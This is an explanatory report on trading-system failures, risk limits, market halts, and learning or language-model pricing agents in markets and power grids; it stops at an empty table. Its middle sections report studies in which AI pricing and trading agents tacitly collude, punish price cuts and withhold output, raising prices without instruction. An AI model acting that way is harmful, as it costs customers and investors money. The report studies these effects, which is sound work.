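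Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If a customer now wanted 100 shares, the server would buy 100, fail to register the purchase, and buy another 100.

The 97 emails that Knight's staff missed began arriving at 8:01 am, an hour and a half before the market opened. They mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages.

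When the market opened, senior staff saw large holdings building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, raised no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

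Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then, the program had turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight had bought $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight's $2 million limit had no effect because the firm had not connected it to the program that sent the orders. At the average rate that morning, the unwanted holdings would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped the program after about 40 seconds, probably before an engineer could have found the faulty server.

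The SEC fined Knight $12 million, mainly for breaking Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets. The SEC (2013) announced that this was the first penalty under the rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to pay for an independent review of its controls. The order did not penalise any individual.

### Citigroup on 2 May 2022

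Knight's staff overlooked their warnings, whereas a trader at Citigroup's London trading business saw a warning and dismissed it. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the morning almost minute by minute.

The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, a group of shares traded together. At 8:54 on a British bank holiday, the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion. The trader checked one box that should have shown this value, but a data feed had failed and the software had substituted a price of minus one, so the box showed minus 58 million. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other boxes on the same screen showed the correct total, so automation bias probably played a part.

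At 8:56 a window listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most reported soft blocks, which a trader could override, and some reported hard blocks, which a trader could not. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because of the missing data. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click. A final window showed a total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale, and the trader clicked "OK".

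| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended orders after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest of the order. That was 0.3% of the mistaken basket but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

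The automatic limits prevented a much larger disaster, but Citigroup had set some of them far too high. The intended basket averaged about $166,000 per company, while the hard block on each company's shares began at $2 billion. Another control suspended sales of a share once its price had moved by 15%. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it. There was no hard block on the total value of a basket, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. Such a block would have stopped everything at once.

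The algorithm's pace also helped, because it was meant to spread the sales over the rest of the day, which gave a person time to intervene. At 9:07 the trader looked at a different screen, expecting it to show a position of about $1.1 billion in shares that would gain if prices rose. It showed the opposite, a position of minus $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30.

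Two teams whose job was to watch for such errors did not catch it. One was covering for colleagues on leave and failed to pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders, even though its members were phoning other desks and reading the news to find out why the market had fallen. The other team, whose software had filtered out most of the alerts, sent an email at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader had approved the order twice without noticing the error, then found it by comparing the result with a figure already in mind, which the monitoring teams did not have.

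The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 for failing to act with due skill and care, failing to control its affairs properly, and breaking a rule that requires trading systems to prevent erroneous orders. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it another £33,880,000 on similar grounds and for breaking the PRA's own rules on algorithmic trading. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, described this as the PRA's first enforcement action under those rules. Both regulators penalised the firm and did not name the trader in their notices, so they did not put the blame on the person closest to the machine.

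### How much the fines changed

Citigroup changed its controls soon after the error, two years before it was fined. It cut the $2 billion limit to $250 million within three days, restored the 5% price control a day later, and added a hard block on whole baskets on 13 May. The Prudential Regulation Authority had criticised the firm's trading controls repeatedly since 2018, and in that year a smaller error in share trading had cost Citigroup $2.7 million. The firm had made many repairs in response, but it did not add the hard block until after the larger error.

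Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised it for making changes that would only prevent "the exact problem at hand from recurring".

The size of the penalties is a poor guide to how much firms stand to lose from a trading error. Knight's fine was less than 3% of its trading loss, and the loss did far more damage to the company, which merged with a rival the following year. The British fines on Citigroup, however, exceeded its loss. Fines matter most to firms whose errors mainly cost other people money. Knight's errors partly did so, since they moved the price of 37 shares by more than 10% and some investors bought or sold on worse terms as a result. Its fine went to the US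 Treasury rather than to those investors.

### Limits that firms must set

Both firms broke rules that were already in force. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. Under the rule, a broker must have controls that can block an order before it reaches the market if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has an unreasonable price or size, or appears to duplicate another. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

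European rules go into more detail. A set of technical standards known as RTS 6, issued under the EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, has applied since January 2018, and Britain kept the same requirements when it left the EU. A firm that trades by algorithm must:

- test an algorithm before first using it or substantially updating it, in an environment separate from the live market;
- set automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages it sends;
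- watch its trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds;
- have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders.

Before a firm can send an order that one of these limits has blocked, its risk staff must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. This is a much better use of human approval than Citigroup's window, because the person is reviewing one unusual order that they did not just type themselves.

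The kill function is of limited help because somebody has to decide to use it, and Knight's staff spent 45 minutes trying to understand the problem instead of disconnecting the program. Cancelling outstanding orders also doesn't reverse completed trades. Even with an alert after five seconds, Knight would have built up about $12 million of unwanted holdings before anyone could react. An automatic limit works even if nobody understands the fault, but only if it is set at a sensible level, and RTS 6 mostly leaves firms to choose their own levels.

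### Price bands and halts

Exchanges also need their own controls, in case a firm's limits fail or several firms react to one another. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial circuit breaker that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. It acted only after the price had moved that far, so from 2013 American exchanges replaced it with price bands. For most large companies, nobody can trade at a price more than 5% above or below the average of the last five minutes, except near the close, when the bands are wider. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

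A price band would have prevented the one-cent trades of 2010. A share averaging $40 could have traded only between $38 and $42, so an order to sell at any price would have waited for a buyer at $38 or more.

A separate circuit breaker covers the whole American stock market. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. The thresholds were higher in 2010, and the Flash Crash did not reach them. In Europe each exchange sets its own thresholds under the general requirements of MiFID II.

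### Do halts calm a market or draw trading forward?

Suppose trading halts when a market falls 7%, and the market has already fallen 6%. Investors who might have waited until tomorrow to sell have a reason to sell now, while they still can. If many investors reason this way, their selling pushes the market down to 7% and triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994).

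China's experience in January 2016 is the best-known example. A new rule stopped trading in shares for 15 minutes when the main index had fallen 5% and closed the market for the day when it had fallen 7%. On the rule's first day, the index fell 5%, and about six minutes after trading resumed it was down 7%. Three days later the same thing happened, but the index took only a minute or two to reach the 7% limit after trading resumed. The regulator then suspended the rule. The two thresholds were so close that anyone who failed to sell after the first halt could expect to have to wait until the next day. Share prices were falling for other reasons too, so the episode does not show how much of the selling the rule caused.

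The American breaker did better in March 2020, when market falls during the pandemic triggered it four times. The index never fell by 13%, and a working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Some of the group's members operated the halts, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts. The central bank also intervened heavily that month, which makes the effect of a 15-minute break harder to isolate.

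Halts in individual shares have a mixed record as well. In *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (1994), Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin compared halts with similar periods in which trading had continued. On the first full day after a halt, volume was 230% higher than after the comparison periods, and volatility was also higher. The halts they studied mostly concerned company news rather than malfunctioning programs. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 halts under the price bands, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders found it hard to price these funds when they could not trade all the shares in them, and some funds sold for far less than those shares were worth.

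The evidence best supports halts that are short, cover everything that trades together, and deal with a temporary shortage of buyers. The five-second pause of 2010 met the first and last of these conditions. A halt does little when investors have good reasons to sell. Sarah Breeden's proposed market-wide control on AI trading could also produce a magnet effect if agents learned to anticipate it.

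### Applying the rules to agents that learn

The FCA's notice on Citigroup defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. An agent that places orders meets this definition, whether it was trained by reinforcement learning or runs on a language model, but an agent that only recommends trades to a person does not. Rule 15c3-5 also covers agents' orders, because it applies to the orders a broker sends to the market regardless of whether a program or a person chose them.

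Limits on orders therefore carry over to learning agents quite well. A program that blocks any basket above $4 billion does so whether a trader mistyped a number, a faulty server repeated an order or a language model misread an instruction.

The testing rules are harder to apply. A bank might test a learning agent on Monday and find that it behaves differently by Friday, after thousands of small adjustments, none of which was a substantial update. The bank could switch off learning while the agent trades and test each retrained version before releasing it, but the agent would then adapt more slowly. A supplier's update can also make the bank's tests out of date, as with the retailer's refund agent.

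Testing the agent alone would not be enough either. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time and never following an order through all of them. A language-model agent often works by passing information between several tools, so every tool could pass its own test and the bank could still miss an error in how they work together.

A language model usually takes seconds to make each decision, which is slow for these markets, but it can hand an order to a fast execution algorithm, as Citigroup's trader did. If it uses the same screen as the trader, it can also override the same soft blocks. To prevent this, a firm would have to turn those warnings into hard limits or send them to a person who had not seen the order.

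## Do learning agents do harm that nobody ordered? Evidence from pricing experiments and markets

Knight Capital's program malfunctioned and Citigroup's trader typed a number into the wrong box, and sensible limits would have caught both errors. A pricing program that learns could do harm while working properly and within every limit, if it found by trial and error that it earned more when prices stayed high. Economists have studied this mostly by letting programs compete in simulated markets, where they often keep prices high without being told to. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how far it applies to real shops, exchanges and power markets.

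### How a program learns what to charge

Most of the experiments use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that the computer scientist Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it might face and a column for each action it might take. Each cell holds a Q-value, an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from taking that action in that situation. After each action, the program updates one cell:

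*new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + δ × best value in the new situation)*

The learning rate, α, is the weight the agent gives to new information. The discount factor, δ, is how much a euro of profit next period is worth compared with a euro now.

Suppose two shops both charge 1.80 euros for the same item, with α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95. One shop's program currently assigns a value of 100 to keeping its price and 100 to cutting it to 1.70. If it keeps the price, it earns 5 euros and faces the same situation again. The new information is 5 + 0.95 × 100 = 100, so the estimate does not change. If it cuts the price, it attracts customers and earns 8 euros, but the best value in the new situation is only 90, because the other shop has tended to respond by cutting its own price. The new information is 8 + 0.95 × 90 = 93.5, and the value of cutting falls to 0.85 × 100 + 0.15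 × 93.5, or about 99. The next time both shops charge 1.80, keeping the price will have the higher estimated value.

A program that always chose the action with the highest estimated value might never discover that it had underestimated another one. The programs therefore have to explore, which means sometimes choosing a price at random. In most experiments, they explore a great deal at first and then less and less. Much of the argument about the results is over whether they explore enough.

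### Two programs in a simple market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market. The programs sold similar products, so a lower price won some of the other's customers. Each unit cost 1 to make. If each program chose its best price for a single period, given the other's price, both would charge about 1.47, which economists treat as the competitive outcome. A monopolist selling both products would charge a little over 1.90.

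Each program could choose among 15 prices, and its memory held only the two prices from the previous period. This gave it 225 possible situations and a table of 3,375 cells, one for each price in each situation. The programs could not communicate, started with no information about demand, and were designed only to increase their own profits.

Calvano and colleagues measured the results with an index of profit gain:

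*profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)*

An index of 0 means full competition, and 1 means that the firms earn as much as a monopolist would. If the competitive profit is 100, the monopoly profit is 150 and the firms earn 140, the index is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. Across a wide range of settings for learning and exploration, the average index was between 0.7 and 0.9. Changes to the market reduced the profit above the competitive level but seldom eliminated it.

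| Simulated market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two firms, standard settings | 0.85 |
| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
| Two firms, with large random changes in demand | 0.70 |
| Two firms that give little weight to future profit (δ = 0.35) | 0.16 |

In the last row, firms hardly care about the future, so they have little reason to keep prices high. The programs priced almost competitively there, and the limited choice of prices could alone account for an index of about 0.12. This suggests that the high prices in the other rows did not come simply from a general failure to learn.

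To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues let the programs settle down, then forced one of them to cut its price for one period. The other program usually cut its price in response. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, it lowered its price to about 1.54, and prices took five to seven periods to return to about where they had been. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price ended up worse off, typically losing 3 to 4% of its future profits. Human cartels deter cheating in much the same way, by starting a price war and later ending it.

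### Punishment or poor exploration?

The economist Joseph Harrington defines collusion as the use of such a scheme of rewards and punishments, and Calvano and colleagues adopted his definition. High prices alone do not meet this definition. A program could also charge high prices by mistake, because it had not learned that it could earn more by undercutting its competitor.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested the punishment more closely by switching off learning in trained programs. They confirmed that prices were high, but concluded that the fall and recovery after a forced cut did not show why. In their analysis, the programs' responses deter only cuts that no profit-maximising seller would choose. Other cuts would raise profits, but the programs never try them, so prices stay high. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) repeated the forced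 cut, then forced one program to raise its price instead. The learned strategies coped with lower prices but not with higher ones, which suggests that the programs had learned only a limited amount about the market. Other researchers have had little time to check Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's paper, but it casts real doubt on the best-known explanation of the high prices.

In an earlier study, *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin simulated a small number of battery operators whose programs used only past prices and profits to learn when to buy and sell electricity. The programs soon made decisions that looked collusive, and Abada and Lambin argued that this could come from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy.

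For instance, a battery program might try selling 80 MWh on an evening when the other program happens to sell a large amount too. The price collapses, so the program assigns a low value to large sales and stops exploring before it can learn that they are usually profitable. If both programs make this mistake, both sell less and the price stays high. Abada and Lambin found that a regulator could improve the outcome by intervening while the programs were still learning. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes another study in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude.

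Customers pay the same high price whether pricing programs punish price cuts or have merely failed to explore other prices, a point that *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) takes from earlier critics. But if the programs have failed to explore, a company with better software could undercut them, and the problem might shrink as software improves. Better software may not help if the programs are punishing price cuts, because it may punish them more effectively.

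### Traders that gain by holding back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, moved the experiment to a simulated financial market and found that each explanation applied under different conditions. Their programs know what an asset is worth and decide how much of it to trade. Other investors do not know its value, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total volume of orders.

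Suppose two traders know that a share priced at 100 euros is worth 112, and every 100 shares they buy raise the price by 1 euro. If each buys 400, the price reaches 108 and each makes 400 × 4 = 1,600 euros. If each buys 300, the price reaches 106 and each makes 300 × 6 = 1,800 euros. Either could then make 2,025 euros for one day by buying 450, which would leave the other with 1,350. Competition therefore tends to push both towards 400.

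Dou and colleagues found that Q-learning programs often learned to trade less aggressively. With little random trading in the market, their profit-gain index was about 0.75, which in the example means 1,750 euros for each trader. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level. The other side of the market bears the cost, and prices reflect the value of assets less accurately.

They identified two routes to this result. One arises when there is little random trading and many investors respond to the price but not to news about the asset's value. The price then shows fairly clearly whether somebody has traded heavily. The programs learn to trade cautiously while the price moves only a little and aggressively after it has moved a lot. This switch to aggressive trading works as a punishment, although no program has information about whom it is trading against.

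When random trading is heavy, or there are few such investors, the price no longer gives a reliable signal. The programs still hold back, because of a bias in how they learn. If a large purchase happens to coincide with a rush of other buyers, the program pays too much, records a heavy loss and rarely tries a large purchase again. If the same purchase happens to go well, the program repeats it and soon lowers its estimate of the profit. It therefore corrects estimates that are too high but leaves many that are too low. An investigator who looked only for punishment would miss this second route, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity" to distinguish it from the first, "artificial intelligence".

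### How long the programs need to train

At one typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle down. A shop that changed its prices every five minutes would take about eight years to reach that point, although the programs began to raise prices well before then. Dou and colleagues' programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At a thousand trades a second, that would take from about six hours to about a year and a half of continuous trading, and the market would have to stay much the same throughout.

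In *Artificial Collusion*, Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined how the Q-learning program works and saw no immediate reason for alarm, because training is long and expensive and a competitor could exploit the program. Calvano and colleagues found that nobody could gain much by exploiting a fully trained program, but left open what a competitor could do while the program was still learning. There is also little evidence that many companies set prices with Q-learning.

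A company could train its program in a simulation before using it, as trading firms often do. But a program trained against one competitor may fail to coordinate with another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though not quite to its earlier level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with learning switched off, and coordination fell by 80%, with nothing carried over from the earlier partnership. Training in a simulation might therefore save time, but it would not produce programs that collude with new competitors from the first day.

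These objections apply mainly to simple Q-learning. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) found high prices with two kinds of deep reinforcement learning, which use neural networks instead of a table. Language models need no special training.

### Language models that set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models into almost the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each model set prices for one firm and was instructed in ordinary language to maximise long-term profit. After each period it saw every firm's price and its own sales and profit. The instructions did not suggest cooperation or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor was a computer. The models reached prices well above the competitive level within 300 periods, or about a day for a shop that reprices every five minutes.

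The wording of the instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase the quantity sold. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to those of a monopolist. A manager could choose either version without thinking about competition law, and a regulator would find it hard to list forbidden phrases.

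Under the first version, the models also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in a session and replaced a model's written reasoning with text from another session about avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than the written reasoning alone, because a language model's written reasoning does not always include what influenced its answer.

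A later version of the paper reports that the results held with GPT-5.2, released by OpenAI in December 2025, at high reasoning effort. GPT-5.2 is no longer the newest model, but the behaviour had already persisted through a large improvement in ability. In another simulation, published in Stanford Computational Antitrust (2026), two language-model agents kept prices above the competitive level without being told to.

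This is less certain to happen between real companies. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most experiments use identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets, while real firms differ in their models, instructions and information. Fish and colleagues did vary the firms' pricing agents and the demand for their products, and still found high prices. But a real market also has new entrants, advertising, suppliers who change their terms and customers who complain. A manager who saw a competitor winning customers could tell the agent to cut its price.

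### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Since 2013 they have had to report price changes to a public authority almost immediately, so researchers have unusually good data. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) compared the profit margins of stations that adopted the software with those of stations that did not.

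Assad and colleagues had no list of adopters, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in how a station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became widely available. Because stations choose whether to adopt, those that expected higher margins might have been more likely to buy the software, and in a simple comparison their higher margins would look like an effect of the software. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption decisions by the stations' headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station.

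Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors, as one would expect if the software raised margins by weakening competition. If it had only helped stations predict demand or manage costs, those stations should have gained too. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. In an earlier version of the study by Assad and colleagues, the increase in two-station markets was 28%. If a station had previously earned 8 cents a litre, that increase would add about 1.10 euros to the price of filling a 50-litre tank.

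The study does not show that the programs learned to collude, because Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations used software and could not inspect how it worked. The software may have followed fixed rules, or several stations may have bought it from the same supplier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary for competition lawyers, discusses the possibility that a software supplier could act as the hub of a cartel, with the firms that adopt its software as the spokes. Investigators would then have a much more obvious party to question than if the programs had learned separately.

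Software can raise prices without learning to collude. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay that found prices rise for all sellers when some can change theirs faster than others. If a fast seller will match any discount within the hour, a slower one gains few customers by offering it. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) reports Brown and MacKay's estimate that pricing algorithms raised prices at large online retailers by 10%.

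Electricity markets are a likely place for similar effects because the same few companies bid against one another every day and market operators publish a lot of data. In 2007 Athina Tellidou and Anastasios Bakirtzis simulated generators that used a form of Q-learning, and found that the generators could learn to withhold capacity and keep prices high. This result and Abada and Lambin's work on batteries make the danger plausible, but there seems to be no field study of bidding software comparable to the one on petrol stations. Such a study would be difficult because a high bid may reflect expensive fuel, a worn battery or a forecast of higher prices later in the evening.

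### Why cartel law looks for an agreement

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. European law covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competition. Two petrol stations generally break neither law if they watch each other's price boards and keep their prices equally high without any contact.

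The law is lenient partly because judges can hardly order a company to ignore its competitors' prices, and partly because economists and judges have thought that people find it very hard to coordinate without communicating. Calvano and colleagues' experiment weakens only the second reason.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes that the American cases on pricing software have so far involved an agreement between people. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to agreeing on prices with other sellers and writing software to carry out the agreement. The software made the cartel more convenient, but the cartel could be proved without it.

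Under EU competition law, very little contact between companies may be enough for a finding of collusion. Eturas, a Lithuanian booking system, sent travel agencies a message that it would cap online discounts at 3%, and then applied the cap. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that agencies which knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they had distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting. Two separate learning programs don't need such a message to coordinate prices, so a court would have nothing comparable that the companies knew about and accepted.

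Some people object to the word "collusion" for this reason. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. His objection is fair as a description of the law, but investors who trade at worse prices lose just as much as they would if the traders had secretly agreed to collude.

### California's AB 325 and the RealPage settlement

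California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, changed the state's competition law to deal with pricing software. It prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing somebody into adopting a price that such an algorithm recommends. The law defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence prices.

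AB 325 also makes it easier to begin a lawsuit. A plaintiff must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, but no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. This could help drivers who suspect collusion between two petrol stations that use the same software to reach the stage at which a court orders the companies to hand over documents. The drivers would still have to prove the agreement to win.

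The law does not cover two companies that each train their own program and never agree with each other or coerce anyone. The outcome is less clear if two competitors separately rent the same language model and give it each other's public prices. A court might decide that they used a common algorithm, but the main prohibition would still require an agreement, and subscribing to the same popular service is weak evidence of one.

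RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued it, alleging that competing landlords supplied private data on their leases and that the software used the data to help them keep rents up. Under a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data to calculate rents, and to train its models on such data only when it is at least 12 months old. It also agreed to change features that aligned landlords' prices or limited rent cuts, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine.

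The settlement binds one company and mainly concerns information that landlords passed through a shared program. It would not affect a landlord whose own program learns only from advertised rents and the landlord's vacancies. AB 325 also deals mostly with shared software, and neither it nor the settlement prohibits high prices that separate programs have learned to set independently.

### Intent in manipulation law

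A single company can also harm a market without any agreement, as the battery company did when its software learned to withhold power. Laws against market manipulation apply to one firm acting alone, but many of them depend on intent. In the United States, for example, spoofing is an offence only if whoever placed the order already intended to cancel it. If a program learned to spoof by itself, a prosecutor would have to find a person with that intention, and the programmer might have intended only to reward the program for making profits.

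American energy regulators face a similar difficulty because their rule against manipulation requires intent or at least recklessness. A prosecutor might well show recklessness if the battery company had never tested its software for withholding, but probably not if the company had been careful.

The EU's regulation on wholesale energy markets, REMIT, focuses more on effects. Under REMIT, an order counts as manipulation if it gives a misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or if it secures the price at an artificial level. In the second case, the company can defend itself by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice. This rule suits learning software better because the regulator can act even when nobody intended to manipulate the market. The company then has to explain bids that its own engineers may not understand.

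### Testing a program's conduct

Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand a company's pricing program and test it in a simulation of the company's industry. Nobody can do that with a human manager. An authority could repeatedly force a price cut, vary the number of competitors and see how the program responds.

It would still have to decide what counts as a failure. Harrington has proposed treating pricing as unlawful when a program's strategy punishes competitors for cutting prices. This test would miss programs that keep prices high because they explored too little. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, it could also flag programs whose responses only look like punishment. A test based on high prices alone would catch more harm, but would also penalise companies whose prices were high for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage.

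A company can apply a broader test to its own pricing program without settling this dispute. Before using the program, it can run it against several kinds of simulated competitor and compare its prices with the competitive level. If the profit gain is 0.8, the company can change the reward, the instructions or the amount of exploration. Simulated competitors will not behave exactly like real ones, so the company would also need to watch its margins after launch. A company that has seen a profit gain that high and uses the program anyway may not have broken cartel law, but it can no longer claim that the high prices were unforeseeable.

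## Are agents that are safe alone safe together? Evidence from electricity and simulated markets

A company can test its own program before using it, but some harm appears only when many programs act at the same moment. Suppose 100,000 homes have 7-kilowatt (kW) electric car chargers, all on a tariff that becomes cheap at midnight. Each charger waits for the cheap rate, as it should. At midnight they all switch on, and demand rises by 700 megawatts (MW) at once, about as much as a large gas-fired power station can supply.

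An electricity grid has to match supply and demand at every moment. When demand jumps, generators slow down slightly and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 cycles a second. Reserve plants and batteries can correct a jump of 700 MW, but customers pay to keep them ready, and the reserves might run out if a power station failed in the same minute. If the chargers instead start at random moments over the next ten minutes, about 167 start each second, adding only 1.2 MW per second, which the grid can easily match.

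No owner would notice the problem, because the car is full by morning either way. An owner who chose to wait five minutes would cut the jump in demand only from 700 MW to 699.993 MW. A manufacturer that tested one charger in a laboratory would also miss the problem, because that charger would work perfectly.

### Britain's random delay

Britain addresses this by regulating the device. Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021), a smart charger must by default wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its power draw. It must also be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and its maximum delay must be remotely adjustable. If their starts were spread over half an hour, our 100,000 chargers would add less than 0.4 MW of demand a second.

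The owner can cancel the delay, and it does not apply when a charger is providing "response" services, in which a company pays owners to let it switch their chargers quickly to steady the grid. A ten-minute wait would make such a service useless, but without it these chargers depend on the company's software to avoid a sudden jump in demand.

Another part of the same regulations helps cause many cars to start charging at once. It defines peak hours as 8 to 11 am and 4 to 10 pm on weekdays, and chargers come with default charging hours outside those periods. If all manufacturers chose 10 pm as the default start, demand would fall during the evening peak but jump at 10 pm. The random delay makes that jump more gradual but doesn't reduce the total. After ten minutes the chargers still draw 700 MW, and a street with 40 of them still needs 280 kW from a local transformer that may have only 200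 kW to spare.

The official guidance on *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* is for businesses that sell charge points, and OPSS, the government's product safety office, enforces the rules. Placing the duty on sellers is sensible because each seller sets the default for thousands of chargers, while an owner controls only one. OPSS also doesn't have to show that any particular charger caused a problem.

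### What has happened on real grids

Engineers had already met this problem with much simpler devices. German rules once required many solar power systems to disconnect if the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 cycles a second. This was a sound precaution for one system, since a high frequency means there is too much power. But as solar power spread, so many systems shared the setting that on a sunny day they could all have disconnected together, removing far more power than the 3,000 MW of fast reserves that continental Europe kept. Engineers found the danger before it caused a blackout, by adding up the systems that shared the setting. From 2012, Germany had network operators refit about 300,000 systems so that they would not all stop at once, and electricity customers paid for the work through their bills.

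On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line in Britain, and an offshore wind farm and a gas-fired power station together lost about 980 MW of output, just within the 1,000 MW loss that the grid's operator had prepared for. But about 500 MW of small generators also disconnected, because the disturbance triggered their protective settings. More of the gas-fired station then failed, and automatic equipment cut off about 1.1 million customers to save the rest of the grid.

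These generators followed fixed rules, so an investigator could calculate from their settings what they would do together. This calculation is much harder for software that plans or learns.

### RAND's simulated grid

Researchers therefore use simulations to study what such software might do. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, adapts an existing model of an electricity grid. Generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which supply groups of consumers, choose how much demand to take on. Each pursues its own profit but also loses from any mismatch between total supply and demand. At each step, the model picks one generator or aggregator at random and lets it change its plan, unless a simulated communications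 fault has cut it off.

The operator usually picks the option with the highest payoff, but sometimes picks a worse one. It picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(*T* × payoff), so a higher *T* makes it favour good options more strongly. With *T* at 1 and three options with payoffs of 5, 4 and 0, it would pick them about 73%, 27% and 0.5% of the time.

Tapia and colleagues tested four advantages that AI might give an operator: considering every option instead of only those close to its current plan, deciding more often, losing contact half as often, and choosing the best option more reliably. They gave each advantage to between one and about a dozen operators of each kind, and ran every case 50 times for 1,000 steps. They measured the grid's performance by adding up the operators' payoffs; the best possible total was about 0. Only the first advantage, considering every option,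 made the grid perform worse as more operators had it.

| Operators able to consider every option | Where the simulated grid ended up |
|---|---|
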